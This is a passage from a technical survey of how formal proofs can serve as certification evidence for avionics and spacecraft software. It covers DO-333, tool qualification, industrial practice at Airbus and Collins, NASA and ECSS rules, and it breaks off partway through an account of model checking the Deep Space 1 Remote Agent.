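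A proof's assumptions need their own evidence. A prover can confirm that every call to the rate limiter inside the program keeps both inputs between −1000 and 1000. If a value comes from a sensor, the evidence must come from the hardware's specification or from tests. The Ariane 5 engineers left a conversion unprotected because of such an assumption about velocity.

### Conservative representations

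The supplement's term for a faithful formal version is a conservative representation: whatever is true of it must also be true of the original. Joyce illustrates this with a system that switches electrical power. In a slightly adapted version, input `x` turns the power on, `z` turns it off, and `y` also turns it on. An engineer wants a simpler model that leaves out `y`, and has two options:

- **Delete `y`.** Only `x` can then turn the power on.
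- **Leave the cause open.** While the power is off, it may come on at any time.

Both models satisfy `G(x → (on W z))`, which correctly says that after `x` the power stays on until `z`. The first model also satisfies `G(z → (off W x))`, which means that after `z` the power stays off until `x`. This is false of the real system, because `y` can also turn the power on. Only the second model is conservative, meaning that anything proved about it also holds for the real system, although it may produce counterexamples that could never happen.

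Whether it is safer for a formalized requirement to be stricter or looser than the English depends on how the proof uses it. If the aim is to prove that code meets the requirement, the formula must be at least as strict as the English. Changing "immediately" to "eventually" would let faulty code pass. But if the formula is a premise, as in a proof that several low-level requirements together satisfy a high-level one, it must be no stricter than the English. Otherwise, the proof could rely on a restriction that a programmer working from the English would never see.

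Developers have to show by review or analysis that the formal statement is conservative. Brown and colleagues warn that this may be difficult if the formal and informal versions differ greatly. Joyce adds that it is not entirely clear what demonstration would be acceptable.

### What a proof can show at each level

DO-178C normally relies on reviews and analyses for the requirements, design and source code, and on tests for the executable code. Formal analysis can contribute at every level:

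| Item | What a formal analysis can help to show | What needs another method |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements | They comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and trace to their parents | Whether a derived requirement is correct and has a reason to exist |
| Low-level requirements | The same, relative to the high-level requirements | The same |
| Software architecture | It is consistent, and programs sharing a computer cannot interfere with each other | Any design standards that a tool cannot check |
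| Source code | It complies with the low-level requirements and has no errors such as overflow | Any coding standards that a tool cannot check |
| Executable object code | Its worst-case execution time, its stack use and, in some cases, its compliance with requirements | Its behaviour on the real hardware |

Proof suits some of these objectives better than testing does. For example, a formal analysis can sometimes show that something never happens, which no finite set of tests can do. The requirements must first be checked for consistency, because a prover can derive any conclusion from contradictory ones.

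Proofs can also support traceability. To trace downwards, the developer proves that the low-level requirements together satisfy the high-level one. To trace upwards, the developer shows that each low-level requirement is necessary, for example by removing it and checking that the proof fails. If the proof still succeeds, the requirement may be redundant, or it may be a derived requirement that people have to review.

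Executable code was the hardest level for the group because DO-178B allowed only tests at that level. Brown and colleagues expect that testing will always be mandatory and the main way to verify this code. A proof about source code can replace some of the tests if the developer meets an additional objective by showing that compilation preserves the proved properties. Brown and colleagues compare this to testing, where developers already measure coverage on the source code to judge whether they have tested the compiled program enough.

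### Why structural coverage does not apply to proofs

A proof accounts for every path and every value within its assumptions without running the code, so a structural coverage percentage would not measure its quality. But engineers also use structural coverage to find code that does not correspond to any requirement, and a proof can miss such code.

Suppose a programmer left a debugging line in the rate limiter, just before it returns its result:

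```c
    if (prev == 777) trim = 0;
    return prev + step;
```

Here `trim` is an unrelated control setting stored elsewhere in the program. If the contract constrains only the returned value, its proof still succeeds. Requirements-based tests are unlikely to use exactly 777, so the coverage tool would report that the assignment never ran, and an engineer would find it.

DO-333 therefore replaces structural coverage with four activities. Moy and Ledinot describe how Airbus carried out each of them in unit proof, its method of proving that C functions satisfy their contracts.

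### Coverage of each requirement

Every requirement that the developer verifies formally needs its own formal analysis. A proof covers every input that its assumptions allow, so the developer does not have to decide how many test cases are enough. However, the assumptions can leave gaps. If the rate limiter's precondition allowed only positive targets, the proof would still succeed but would cover only about half of the inputs. The developer therefore has to verify every assumption.

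Airbus proves each low-level requirement for all inputs and verifies every assumption behind the proof.

### Completeness of the requirements

The developer must also show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output. For the rate limiter, a solver can confirm that exactly one of the contract's three cases applies to any pair of inputs. A text search can then find cases that omit an output, and a manual review completes the check.

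At Airbus, the theorem prover checks that each contract specifies some behaviour for every possible input. An engineer then checks by hand that the contract gives an accurate value for every output under every condition. If a developer cannot show completeness, the rules as drafted in 2010 require them to return to structural coverage.

This check covers only the inputs and outputs that the developer has listed. It would pass the rate limiter's contract, which does not mention `trim`. It also cannot find a requirement that nobody thought of, as Moy and Ledinot acknowledge.

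### Unintended data flow

The third activity finds the debugging line. An analysis tool works out which outputs of the code depend on which inputs. According to the design, the rate limiter's result depends on `prev` and `target`, and the function changes nothing else. The tool would report that the code also changes `trim`, whose new value depends on `prev`. The developer must then either remove the line or add the missing requirement.

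If `trim` does belong in the design, it becomes an output, and the completeness check requires the contract to specify its value. The proof would then fail unless the contract allowed for the special treatment of 777.

Airbus's proof tool extracts the actual data flows from the C code, and an engineer compares them with those specified in the design.

### Extraneous code

Extraneous code is code that does not trace to any requirement. It includes dead code, which is present by mistake and can never run. Suppose the rate limiter also contained this line:

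`if (step > 5 && step < -5) step = 0;`

No number is both above 5 and below −5, so the assignment never runs, and the proof succeeds whatever the assignment does. Data-flow analysis may not reveal the problem either, because `step` already depends on the same two inputs.

DO-333 calls for "review or analysis (other than formal)" to find extraneous code. Moy and Ledinot explain that no practical formal tool can find all of it, because no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether a given line can run. A tool that treats doubtful lines as reachable misses some dead code, while one that reports every doubtful line gives too many false alarms.

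At Airbus, an independent reviewer reads the source code specifically to find unreachable parts, since the other three activities have already accounted for all the code that can run. This task is easier with testing, because a coverage tool automatically lists the lines that never ran.

### Choosing proof or tests for a whole component

The drafting group found no practical way to combine proofs and tests when measuring the coverage of a single software component. Joyce reports that conventional structural coverage applies if a developer uses any testing to show that the executable code meets its requirements.

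Suppose a component has 100 low-level requirements, and engineers prove 95 of them and test the other five. The five tests would run only a small part of the code, leaving the rest as gaps in the coverage analysis. The engineers would then have to write tests for many requirements they had already proved, or prove the last five as well. The group recognised that researchers might one day find a practical way to combine proof and testing.

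Joyce was also concerned that formal methods were not commonly used to detect unintended functions. Without a practical way to do this, a developer might have to do almost as much testing as before. Unit proof largely resolves this concern for individual functions in the code, because each has few enough inputs and outputs for an engineer to list them all. The concern is harder to resolve when the proof shows that a large program has one important property, such as never activating two modes at once. Such a proof leaves most of the program's outputs unspecified, so it cannot meet the completeness requirement by itself.

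### Three techniques on one flight guidance system

NASA commissioned its DO-333 case studies in 2012 because it expected developers to need more guidance than the supplement provided. Darren Cofer and Steven Miller of Rockwell Collins led the work, published in 2014. They applied each family of formal methods to a different part of a dual-channel flight guidance system.

| Technique | Part of the system | Kind of evidence | Objectives it can support |
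|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | Synchronisation of the two channels | A proof that a computer has checked, with its assumptions stated | Compliance with the level above, consistency |
| Model checking | Mode logic | A result for each property, with a counterexample if it fails | Compliance of the design with the high-level requirements, consistency |
| Abstract interpretation | Source code of the control laws | A list of possible run-time errors, or proof that there are none | Accuracy and consistency of the source code |

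Synchronisation between channels is a good subject for theorem proving because each channel may run on its own clock and messages take time to arrive. For example, a designer may want only one channel to be in command at any time, even while the pilot is switching between them. With a theorem prover, the developer can treat the message delay as an unknown number and prove the property for every value within stated limits. Those limits are assumptions of the proof, so the developer has to justify them.

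For the mode logic, the developer can write one or more properties for each high-level requirement and check the design model against them. For the control laws, abstract interpretation can show that the code never divides by zero or overflows, but not that the steering commands are correct. The developer therefore still needs tests or another kind of proof to show that the code complies with the low-level requirements.

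The case studies focus on the verification objectives in Section 6 of DO-178C. They show what an applicant could submit to an authority, but are weaker evidence that the authority would accept it.

### How the authorities recognise DO-333

A supplement from an industry body has little regulatory force until the authorities recognise it. The FAA recognised DO-178C and its supplements in July 2013 through *Airborne Software Assurance* (AC 20-115C), and EASA issued its own version that September. The current AC 20-115D and AMC 20-115D replaced these documents in 2017.

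EASA says that applicants who use formal methods should apply DO-333, always together with DO-178C. If they also use another technique that has a supplement, such as model-based development, both supplements apply. A company that generates code from Simulink models and proves properties of it may therefore have to follow both.

The applicant has to explain its use of proof in the plan for software aspects of certification. The plan must state which objectives from which documents apply to each software component, and how the planned activities will satisfy them. The authority can therefore object before the developer has spent much on proof.

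A company that develops new software under its accepted DO-178B processes, including any formal methods, cannot declare that the software satisfies DO-178C. Similar conditions apply when it modifies older software.

The planned successor, AC 20-115E, is unlikely to change much for formal methods. The FAA calls it a "potential" revision and mentions no change to DO-333. The supplement behind it, DO-395, also covers service history (evidence from earlier use of the same software), so the revision could give developers another source of evidence besides tests and proofs. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Advisory Circulars (ACs) Open for Comment* listed no draft of AC 20-115E in late November 2026.

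### Whether a proof should count for more than tests

The best argument for giving proofs more weight is that tests cover so little of a program. About 4 million input pairs satisfy the rate limiter's precondition. A team running a hundred tests a second could try them all in 11 hours. If the function also depended on one stored value with the same range, testing every combination would take two and a half years. In practice, a unit test tries perhaps a dozen pairs, while the proof covers all 4 million.

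Yet DO-333 gives no extra credit for this, because an objective is either met or not. A developer who uses proof also has to do more work on soundness, assumptions and compilation. Airbus still made savings from unit proof after accounting for that work, so the work does not necessarily make proof uneconomic.

The argument for keeping both proofs and tests is that they fail in different ways. A test on the target computer can expose a false assumption about the processor or the compiler. A single false assumption or tool error can invalidate hundreds of proofs, whereas a badly written test usually affects only one requirement. Joyce asks whether authorities should limit how many requirements a single theorem-proving result may address.

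Tests can also catch mistakes in formalisation, but only if the tester works from the English requirement. In Airbus's newer process, contracts and test checks come from the same formal requirement, so if that requirement is wrong, both the proof and the test will accept the wrong behaviour.

There is a strong case for relying on proof for single functions. Their contracts can be complete, the main risk is an untested combination of inputs, and developers have other ways to check the compiler, so unit tests would add little to a proof. The case is weaker for requirements that involve timing or hardware, because a proof has to assume much of what a test would check. DO-333 allows for both situations, but its coverage rule is harder to defend, since a developer who proves 95 of a component's 100 requirements may save hardly any testing.

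## What holds back the use of formal evidence

Developers have been able to claim credit for proofs under DO-333 since 2011, but few have reported doing so. Moy wrote in *Formal program verification in avionics certification* (2017) that, five years after DO-333 was adopted, no avionics certification project had acknowledged using it. Moy manages the SPARK product at AdaCore, which would have had good reason to publicise an example.

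### What companies have disclosed

Companies use formal tools on flight software either to find errors or to earn credit. They need nobody's permission to look for errors, because they still carry out every review and test that DO-178C requires. Credit depends on the authority's agreement. Published examples include both:

| Software | What the formal tools did | Standing with the authority |
|---|---|---|
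| Rockwell Collins display and flight control logic | Found design errors by model checking | Agreement not needed for this purpose |
| C-130J military transport, from 1997 | Proved critical properties of control software in SPARK | Used in DO-178 certification, objectives not specified |
| Airbus A380, A400M and A350 | Proved C functions in place of unit tests | Authorised as an alternative method under DO-178B |
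| Three later Airbus products | Proved nearly all C functions in place of unit tests | Plans accepted by January 2020 |
| Collins Aerospace crew alerting | Automated design reviews and generated tests | First used for certification in September 2018 |

The three later Airbus products come closest to the acknowledgement that Moy found missing. *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* reports on two years of the company's new process, which it had made mandatory for all new in-house avionics software. Developers had proved 98.5% of 3,315 C functions and tested the rest, and the slides explicitly connect the process to DO-333. But the slides do not report a completed approval, because an authority accepts plans early in a project and Airbus had not yet finished the first of these products.

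Airbus also works around the difficulty of combining proofs and tests in one component. According to Brahmi and colleagues, a configuration file records whether engineers prove each function or test it to the applicable structural coverage criterion. Engineers can then test about 50 functions without having to write tests for the 3,265 proved ones, provided that the authority accepts coverage measured function by function.

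Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, uses formal tools differently, to generate ordinary tests that then earn the certification credit. A model checker tries to prove that no input reaches a certain branch of the program. If the proof fails, the counterexample is a sequence of inputs that does reach the branch, and engineers can run that sequence as a test. Cofer (2019), in *FM@Collins*, put the saving at $1.5 million on one programme and expected two more such tools to reach certification projects in 2020. The approach is appealing because verification accounts for 42 of the objectives for the most critical software, and engineers meet most of them by hand (Wagner 2019, *Automating Avionics Certification activities using Formal Methods*).

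The public record probably understates the use of formal tools. Miller writes in *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* that companies routinely use proprietary formal systems but publish little about them and sometimes call them by other names, such as "model-based" development. But unpublished successes give the next applicant no example to show a certification authority.

### How much trust a tool needs

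A prover with a bug could report faulty code as correct, so an authority wants evidence about the tool as well as the proof. DO-330 describes how to provide that evidence through tool qualification. According to Cofer's *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (2015), a developer has to qualify a tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a required process, unless someone verifies its output. Qualification is meant to give at least as much confidence in the tool as in the process it replaces. Authorities grant credit for a tool's qualification only within a particular project.

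DO-178C uses three criteria to determine the tool qualification level (TQL), which runs from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5:

| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: its output becomes part of the flight software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: it verifies something, and its result also excuses another activity | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
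| Criterion 3: it only verifies something | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A verification tool that replaces testing can have a much lower qualification level than a tool that writes code. A faulty code generator can put an error into the aircraft's software, while a faulty verification tool does harm only if it misses an error already there.

Criterion 2 covers developers who rely on one result for several purposes. *Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards* gives the example of someone who proves that code conforms to its low-level requirements and then uses the proof to justify omitting other work. Airbus's process could fall under this criterion, because a proof replaces both the unit test and the review that compares the source code with the low-level requirements. If an authority decided that the prover automates one of these activities and justifies omitting the other, the tool would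 need TQL-4 at levels A and B.

TQL-5 sets objectives only for the tool's user, who writes down what the tool is supposed to do and runs test cases to show that it does so. The other four levels add objectives for the tool's developer, which Cofer describes as essentially the same as those for the safety-critical software itself. University researchers who build a prover rarely keep the records needed to meet the developer objectives.

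Cofer argues that researchers often overestimate the requirements for verification tools. DO-333 requires the underlying method to be sound, and the typical evidence is peer-reviewed papers. This gives a practical answer to Joyce's question about what to show an authority. Qualification addresses whether the tool implements the method correctly, and at TQL-5 this means testing the tool. An authority may therefore trust a proof about every possible input because the prover passed a finite number of tests. Cofer acknowledges that the evidence required for qualification does not match the right way to establish confidence in formal tools.

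### Keeping a tool qualified

Formal tools passed qualification years before DO-333 existed. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues) describes how Airbus used the prover Caveat and two analysers, one for execution time and one for stack use, to meet DO-178B objectives, and had to qualify all three.

The larger burden may be keeping a tool qualified as it changes. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the C model checker that Wang and colleagues used on the Lockheed Martin problems, lists what DO-330 would require: a document of operational requirements, a verification plan, a process for handling anomalies, and controls to ensure that developers use the qualified version. Researchers improve ESBMC continually, and each release that changes its capabilities may need qualifying again.

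Even an unchanged tool may need qualifying several times. Brahmi and colleagues explain that a qualification applies to a defined context, which includes the tool's settings, the processor, the operating system and the libraries. Three groups of settings on four kinds of machine with two operating systems would make 24 contexts. Companies have had to keep obsolete computers running, or simulate them, because an older project's tools were qualified on them. Airbus automated much of the qualification work. When an engineer runs a tool, the process manager checks whether it is qualified for the current context and, if not, runs the qualification tests.

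Companies can also buy part of the evidence needed to qualify a tool. MathWorks' *DO Qualification Kit (for DO-178 and DO-254)* provides plans, requirements and test cases for specific versions of its Simulink and Polyspace verification tools. An open-source prover has no vendor to prepare such a kit, so its users won't have one unless somebody pays for it.

### NASA's trial qualifications

Between 2014 and 2016, NASA, with encouragement from the FAA, funded two studies to find out whether formal tools could be qualified. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes the first, in which Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa simulated a qualification of Kind 2, the model checker that Mavridou and colleagues used. Kestrel Technology led the second, with Honeywell and SIFT. According to NASA, they simulated qualifications of Java PathFinder, a model checker, and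 CodeHawk, which uses abstract interpretation.

Both teams published their qualification documents, so an applicant can adapt them. No authority ruled on either set in a real project, so the studies are better evidence that engineers can assemble such documents than that a certifier would accept them.

Bush, Oglesby and colleagues report in *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report* that the Kestrel team also examined theoretical threats to soundness and the risks of using several formal tools in a chain. Tinelli (2015) notes in *Issues, challenges and opportunities in the qualification of formal method tools* that formal tools often rely on other formal tools from third parties. For example, Kind 2 passes its formulas to a separate solver, and a bug in either could produce a false proof.

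### Qualifying the checker instead of the prover

Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, investigated a way to avoid qualifying the model checker. When a property fails, an engineer can run the counterexample on the system and see the failure, but most model checkers produce nothing comparable to inspect when a property holds. According to Kind 2's *Proof Certificates*, Kind 2 produces a certificate in that case, a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check.

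The flight director example shows why checking is simpler. The hard part of proving that its two modes are never active together was finding the invariant that no mode is active while the flight director is off. A certificate can combine the property and the invariant into one statement, *I*. Anyone who has *I* only has to confirm that it implies the property and repeat the two checks of a proof by induction.

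A wrong *I* would fail one of these checks, so it doesn't matter how Kind 2 found *I* or whether its search algorithms contain bugs. A solver runs the checks and outputs a proof, and a small program called the LFSC checker confirms that each step of the proof follows from fixed rules. The developer would then qualify the LFSC checker instead of Kind 2 and the solver. New versions of Kind 2 wouldn't affect the qualification, as long as they still produced certificates that the checker accepts.

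One gap is the translation of the engineer's model into formulas. If Kind 2 translates the model incorrectly, the certificate could be a valid proof about a different system, so Kind 2 produces a second certificate to show that the translation is faithful.

The idea of simplifying the user's tool predates DO-330. Xia and DiVito (2005) proposed a hybrid scheme to reduce qualification costs by letting a client use a much simpler model checker. This approach saves the most with code generators. Qualifying a code generator for level A software requires TQL-1, but a separate verifier that checks each generated program may need only TQL-5. *ASTERIOS Checker* describes a certification strategy for real-time flight software that relies on such a verifier.

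Specialists agree less about using two different tools to check each other. Cofer answers "Probably" to the question of whether a developer must still qualify either of two model checkers whose results agree. Frédéric Pothon points out that DO-330 mentions dissimilar tools as an example of an alternative method, but the working group that discussed Pothon's paper on the subject could not reach a consensus, and the proposal was withdrawn.

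### Language models and qualified checkers

A language model that writes flight code would meet criterion 1, so at level A it would need TQL-1 if nobody verified its output. Qualifying the model this way is hardly feasible, because its developer would have to specify its behaviour in detailed requirements and show that it meets them, and nobody knows how to do that for a large neural network.

But a tool does not need to be qualified when a reliable process verifies its output. If a qualified prover checks every function a language model writes, the model has much the same role as a human programmer, who does not need qualification under DO-330 either. Denney and Fischer proposed this approach for conventional code generators in *Formal Safety Certification of Auto-Generated Aerospace Software*. Their tools automatically produced a safety proof for each generated program, along with documentation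 that explained the code and links between the two.

The argument works best when the language model writes only proofs or loop invariants, because the checker can then verify everything that matters about them. When the model writes code, a proof shows only that the code meets its contract, so the developer still has to look for unintended data flow, extraneous code and violations of the coding standard, as with human-written code. The argument fails for formal requirements because no tool can check a formula against what an engineer meant.

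The way people use these models creates two further risks. If the same model writes both the contract and the code, the same misreading of the English requirement may appear in both, and the proof will still succeed. A model that makes thousands of attempts at a proof is also more likely than a person to trigger a bug in the checker that lets a false proof through, and ordinary qualification tests may not include such unusual inputs. It would therefore be sensible to keep the checker very small or to prove it correct.

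### Cost and skills

Surveys of engineers consistently find that a lack of skills is a barrier, but few focus on aerospace. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), which studies engineers at Bosch, cites a 2013 survey in which Davis and colleagues asked 31 people in aerospace about barriers to formal methods and ways to overcome them. That sample is too small to show how common each barrier is.

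*Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (2018) surveyed 216 people from industry and academia, across several fields where failures have serious consequences. Respondents generally found formal methods useful and intended to use them more, but considered them hard to use. Scalability, skills and education were among the main challenges. People who choose to answer a survey about formal methods probably like them more than most engineers do, so their complaints about ease of use are stronger evidence than their enthusiasm.

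Experts who met at the Dagstuhl research centre in 2015 had a similar impression. In *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools (Dagstuhl Seminar 15182)*, Cofer, Klein and colleagues (2015) report that most avionics developers do not know which formal tools suit which problems. Dagstuhl's description of the seminar adds that soundness is "not well understood by most practicing engineers". *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026), written from the perspective of engineers rather than formal methods experts, still recommends making the tools more usable and automated.

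Airbus's experience suggests that a large company can overcome the skills problem. About 60 developers each took a 12-day course before starting work, roughly three person-years of training in total, and specialists supported them afterwards. The tools did most of the proving. Developers had to write loop invariants for 10% of the functions and guide the prover by hand for 2.3%. In one component that Brahmi and colleagues measured, tools generated 78% of the design, code and unit verification data.

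Even after the course, developers sometimes wrote the code before the contract, which defeats much of the contract's purpose, and they complained about having to learn another language for loop invariants. Some designs took more rework than expected. A small supplier would also find it harder than Airbus to build its own languages and compilers.

Future engineers may be no better prepared than current ones. Engineering schools now teach formal methods, which the Airbus slides list as an advantage. But Bernardi and colleagues, who have taught the subject for nearly a decade, report that the vast majority of their students do not understand why a mathematical approach deserves any attention.

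Collins Aerospace reduces the need for training by hiding formal methods inside tools built for a single purpose, such as crew alerting. Cofer distinguishes work that experts do once, such as verifying an operating system kernel, from tools that ordinary developers can use repeatedly. These tools require less skill, but each new kind of software needs its own tool.

### No agreed way to apply DO-333

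Moy considers the lack of consensus about how to apply DO-333 a major roadblock, despite the drafting committee's efforts to explain it. The objective of showing that compilation preserves proved properties is a good example. Airbus meets it by using CompCert, which comes with a mathematical proof. Moy sees no reasonable way to gain enough confidence that a compiler is right in all cases, and suggests running the integration tests twice:

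1. With the SPARK contracts switched on as run-time checks. If the compiler had changed the program's meaning, a contract that engineers had already proved would very probably fail.
2. With the contracts switched off. Identical outputs suggest that compiling the contracts did not affect the rest of the code.

Moy's method works with an ordinary compiler, but it would miss a compiler bug that affects only untested inputs. CompCert's proof covers all inputs, but only for C programs. An authority might reasonably accept both, or accept Moy's method only for less critical software. An applicant needs to know what the authority will accept before spending money on proofs.

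AdaCore discussed its SPARK process with the FAA and EASA to help future applicants, and Moy writes that both authorities look favourably on formal methods. That is a vendor's impression, and a discussion does not commit an authority to granting credit. Authorities grant credit project by project and companies keep their plans confidential, so agreement in one project does little to create a common practice. Published plans from a completed project would probably help more than further guidance.

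### If testing already works

The industry may have little reason to change. Moy and Ledinot knew of no deaths between 1992 and 2013 caused by software that failed to implement its requirements. If that is right, even perfect proofs that code met its requirements would have saved no lives in that period. The MCAS software, which contributed to two later crashes, also met its requirements.

One reply is that the past record may not continue. Airbus has moved more and more functions from hardware to software over four decades, and Brahmi and colleagues describe the growth in the software's size and complexity as exponential. They argue that verification by massive testing no longer scales at a reasonable cost. This argument is more about money than safety, since a company could in principle keep paying for more tests.

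Formal analysis can examine requirements, where the dangerous errors tend to be, but engineers can do this without asking for certification credit. The safety argument therefore supports using formal methods much better than it supports replacing tests with proofs.

The case for giving formal methods certification credit is mainly economic, as its supporters often admit. Cofer's 2019 slides give lower costs as "the real reason" to use formal methods and include cheaper rework among the savings. But the manufacturer keeps those savings, while the certification authority would share the blame if a new kind of evidence missed a fatal error. Certifiers therefore have good reason to be cautious about replacing a method that has such a strong record, even if they find the mathematics convincing.

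### Assurance cases and the Overarching Properties

Some of these difficulties come from DO-178C's form, a fixed list of objectives. An alternative is an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. For the rate limiter, the claim might be that the command never changes by more than 5 units per cycle. The argument would need at least these supporting claims:

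- The C code meets its contract, as a proof shows.
- The contract's assumptions about the inputs hold, according to an analysis of the callers and the sensor's specification.
- The compiled program behaves as the C code prescribes, by CompCert's theorem.
- The processor runs the program correctly and on time, according to timing analysis and tests on the real hardware.

An assurance case makes clear what each piece of evidence contributes and what would fail if an assumption were false. DO-178C lists the evidence but leaves much of the reasoning unstated. In the Explicate '78 project, NASA reconstructed that reasoning for the FAA as an assurance case that expresses the arguments DO-178C contains or implies.

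The Overarching Properties go further by replacing the list of objectives with three properties that the developer must argue for. Specialists from the FAA, NASA and industry developed them in the 2010s:

- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people want from the system.
- **Correctness:** the implementation behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
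- **Innocuity:** any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect.

Proof is most useful for correctness. The debugging line that changed `trim` would violate innocuity, while the faults in MCAS concerned intent. This approach would also let the developer of the component with 95 proved requirements and five tested ones argue that the proofs and tests together cover the whole component, without having to satisfy a coverage rule designed for tests alone.

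The disadvantage is that a certifier has to judge every argument on its merits. With a fixed list, applicants know in advance what they must produce, and certifiers can compare projects. Without one, the lack of shared practice that already hampers DO-333 could affect every kind of evidence. DO-178C allows alternative methods, so an applicant could propose an argument based on the Overarching Properties, but would have to persuade the authority much as Airbus did under DO-178B.

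Software might reduce the work of judging such arguments. DARPA, the US defence research agency, set up the ARCOS programme to automate the evaluation of assurance evidence, so that certifiers can quickly determine whether a system's risk is acceptable. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) describes one of its projects, in which SRI International, Honeywell and the University of Washington use formal tools to produce evidence while developers build new software. A program can check that every claim has up-to-date evidence and that the proofs are valid, but a certifier would still have to decide whether the claims are enough to show that the aircraft is safe.

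## Formal evidence for spacecraft software

The agency that buys or flies a spacecraft sets the rules for its software and decides whether the developer has met them. Aviation authorities do not certify spacecraft, and governments license commercial launches mainly to protect people on the ground. A developer who wants to rely on a proof therefore has to persuade the customer to accept it, and the customer also bears most of the loss if the mission fails.

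### NASA's rules

NPR 7150.2 contains NASA's main requirements for software engineering. Revision D, which was still in NASA's online handbook in September 2026, sorts software into classes from A to F. Class A is for systems that carry people into space, and Class F is for ordinary office computing. A companion document, NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (NASA-STD-8739.8B, 2022), sets out how assurance staff check a project's work.

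These rules apply across the agency, and individual centres, programmes and projects can add their own (Tashakkor, 2024, *Verification and Validation of the OS for NASA*). A project can also ask to drop a requirement, but it must give its reasons and evaluate the risk. A technical authority, an official outside the project's chain of command, reviews the request. An aircraft manufacturer has no comparable way to accept a risk on its passengers' behalf.

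Formal methods have a small place in this system. The assurance standard requires independent reviewers to examine source code with analysis tools, "including but not limited to static, dynamic, composition, and formal analysis tools". Unlike DO-333, it does not require, for example, that a formal method be sound and its assumptions justified. The reviewers must also verify that the project measures code coverage by running tests, and must themselves test every requirement that traces to a hazard. NPR 7150.2D requires full MC/DC on safety-critical components. A proof therefore supplements the tests, and a project that wanted to replace some tests with proofs would have to request an exception.

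The first volume of NASA's *Formal Methods Specification and Verification Guidebook for Software and Computer Systems* (1995) covers how to plan for and introduce formal methods. The current assurance standard does not list the guidebook in its references.

### What independent verification adds

Under DO-178C, independence means that the verifier is not the author. NASA's independent verification and validation (IV&V) demands more:

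- **Technical independence:** the reviewers took no part in developing the system.
- **Managerial independence:** they belong to a different organisation and choose what to analyse, by which methods and when.
- **Financial independence:** the developers do not control their budget.

NASA's *SWE-141* requires independent verification and validation (IV&V) for Category 1 projects, the agency's largest and most critical, and for Category 2 projects in the top two classes of payload risk. Headquarters can also select other projects for IV&V.

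IV&V teams cannot examine everything, so they rank parts of the software by how likely a fault is and how much harm it could do. A team could build a formal model of one risky component without asking the developers to change how they work. The team also forms its own understanding of the mission from the original documents. It could formalise the requirements separately and use a solver to compare its formulas with the developers', although the standard does not require this.

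### The European rules

European space projects use standards from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a joint effort of the European Space Agency (ESA), national agencies and industry associations. ECSS-E-ST-40C covers software engineering and ECSS-Q-ST-80C covers product assurance. Revised editions of both appeared on 30 April 2025. According to slides from ECSS (2022), the group revising the engineering standard included Airbus, ArianeGroup, OHB and Thales Alenia Space, which are among the companies that have to follow it.

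The standards take effect through contracts, and each project can adapt them. The assurance standard (ECSS, 2025) requires the supplier to identify its methods and tools and the customer to agree to them. The supplier must show that its team has suitable experience or training, and that the tools suit the product and will remain available for as long as the software needs maintenance. This last condition could be hard to meet with a prover developed at a university, because a satellite may fly for 15 years.

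For critical software, the supplier must "define, justify and apply measures" to make it dependable and safe. A note lists eleven possible measures, including "use of formal design language for formal proof", full inspection of the source code, independent testing, and unit tests that cover every branch. Formal proof is therefore an accepted option, but the list does not specify how much testing it could replace.

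The engineering standard gives formal methods a role at an earlier stage. Its 2009 edition required suppliers to build a logical model of the functional requirements, and noted that formal methods could prove properties of that model. The change log from ECSS (2025) lists no deleted requirements. However, *Efficient Verification of Safe Space Software with ECSS-E-ST-40C and ECSS-Q-ST-80C*, a page from Ansys, which sells SCADE, says that validation means testing the product against its specifications. The 2025 edition adds an annex on verifying code, but suppliers have little other new guidance. ECSS (2025) put the update of the accompanying 2013 handbook on hold.

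### The Remote Agent and its lock table

NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test new technology. One of the mission's experiments was the Remote Agent, a program that controlled the spacecraft without detailed commands from Earth. One part of the program made plans, another (the Executive) carried them out, and a third diagnosed failures. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe two attempts to verify the Executive, one before the flight and one after.

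The Executive ran several tasks at the same time. One task might need the camera on while another needed it off, so each task first locked the properties it depended on in a shared table. A background process, the daemon, compared this lock table with a database of what was true on board. If a locked property stopped being true, the daemon had to interrupt the tasks that relied on it. Between checks, the daemon slept until the table or the database changed.

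In April and May 1997, a team at NASA's Ames Research Center modelled this mechanism in SPIN. About 3,000 lines of the Executive's code, written in the language LISP, became 500 lines of model, with only a few tasks and properties. The team checked two requirements:

- **Release:** a task releases all its locks before it ends.
- **Abort:** if a locked property breaks, every task that depends on it is eventually stopped. In LTL this is `G(broken → F informed)`.

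SPIN explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, depending on the version of the model, and never took more than 20 seconds. People spent about 12 person-weeks building the model and about one week on the verification.

The team decided informally which details to leave out of the model and did not prove that it kept every error in the code, so finding no errors in the model would not have proved that the Executive had none. This mattered less for finding faults, because every error found in the model turned out to be in the LISP code too.

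### Five errors before the flight

The team used SPIN's counterexamples to find five errors. One violated the release requirement, three violated the abort requirement, and the fifth merely made the program run some code twice. The first four occurred only if the tasks interleaved in an unexpected order.

In the release error, the daemon could interrupt a task that was about to release a lock, leaving the lock in place after the task ended. The programmers had foreseen interruptions and protected all of the task's code except the release itself.

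One of the abort errors was in the daemon. Before going to sleep, it compared a counter of events with the value it remembered, in case something had happened while it was busy. The table shows how it could still miss an event (the counter values are only an illustration):

| Order | Daemon | Rest of the system | Event counter |
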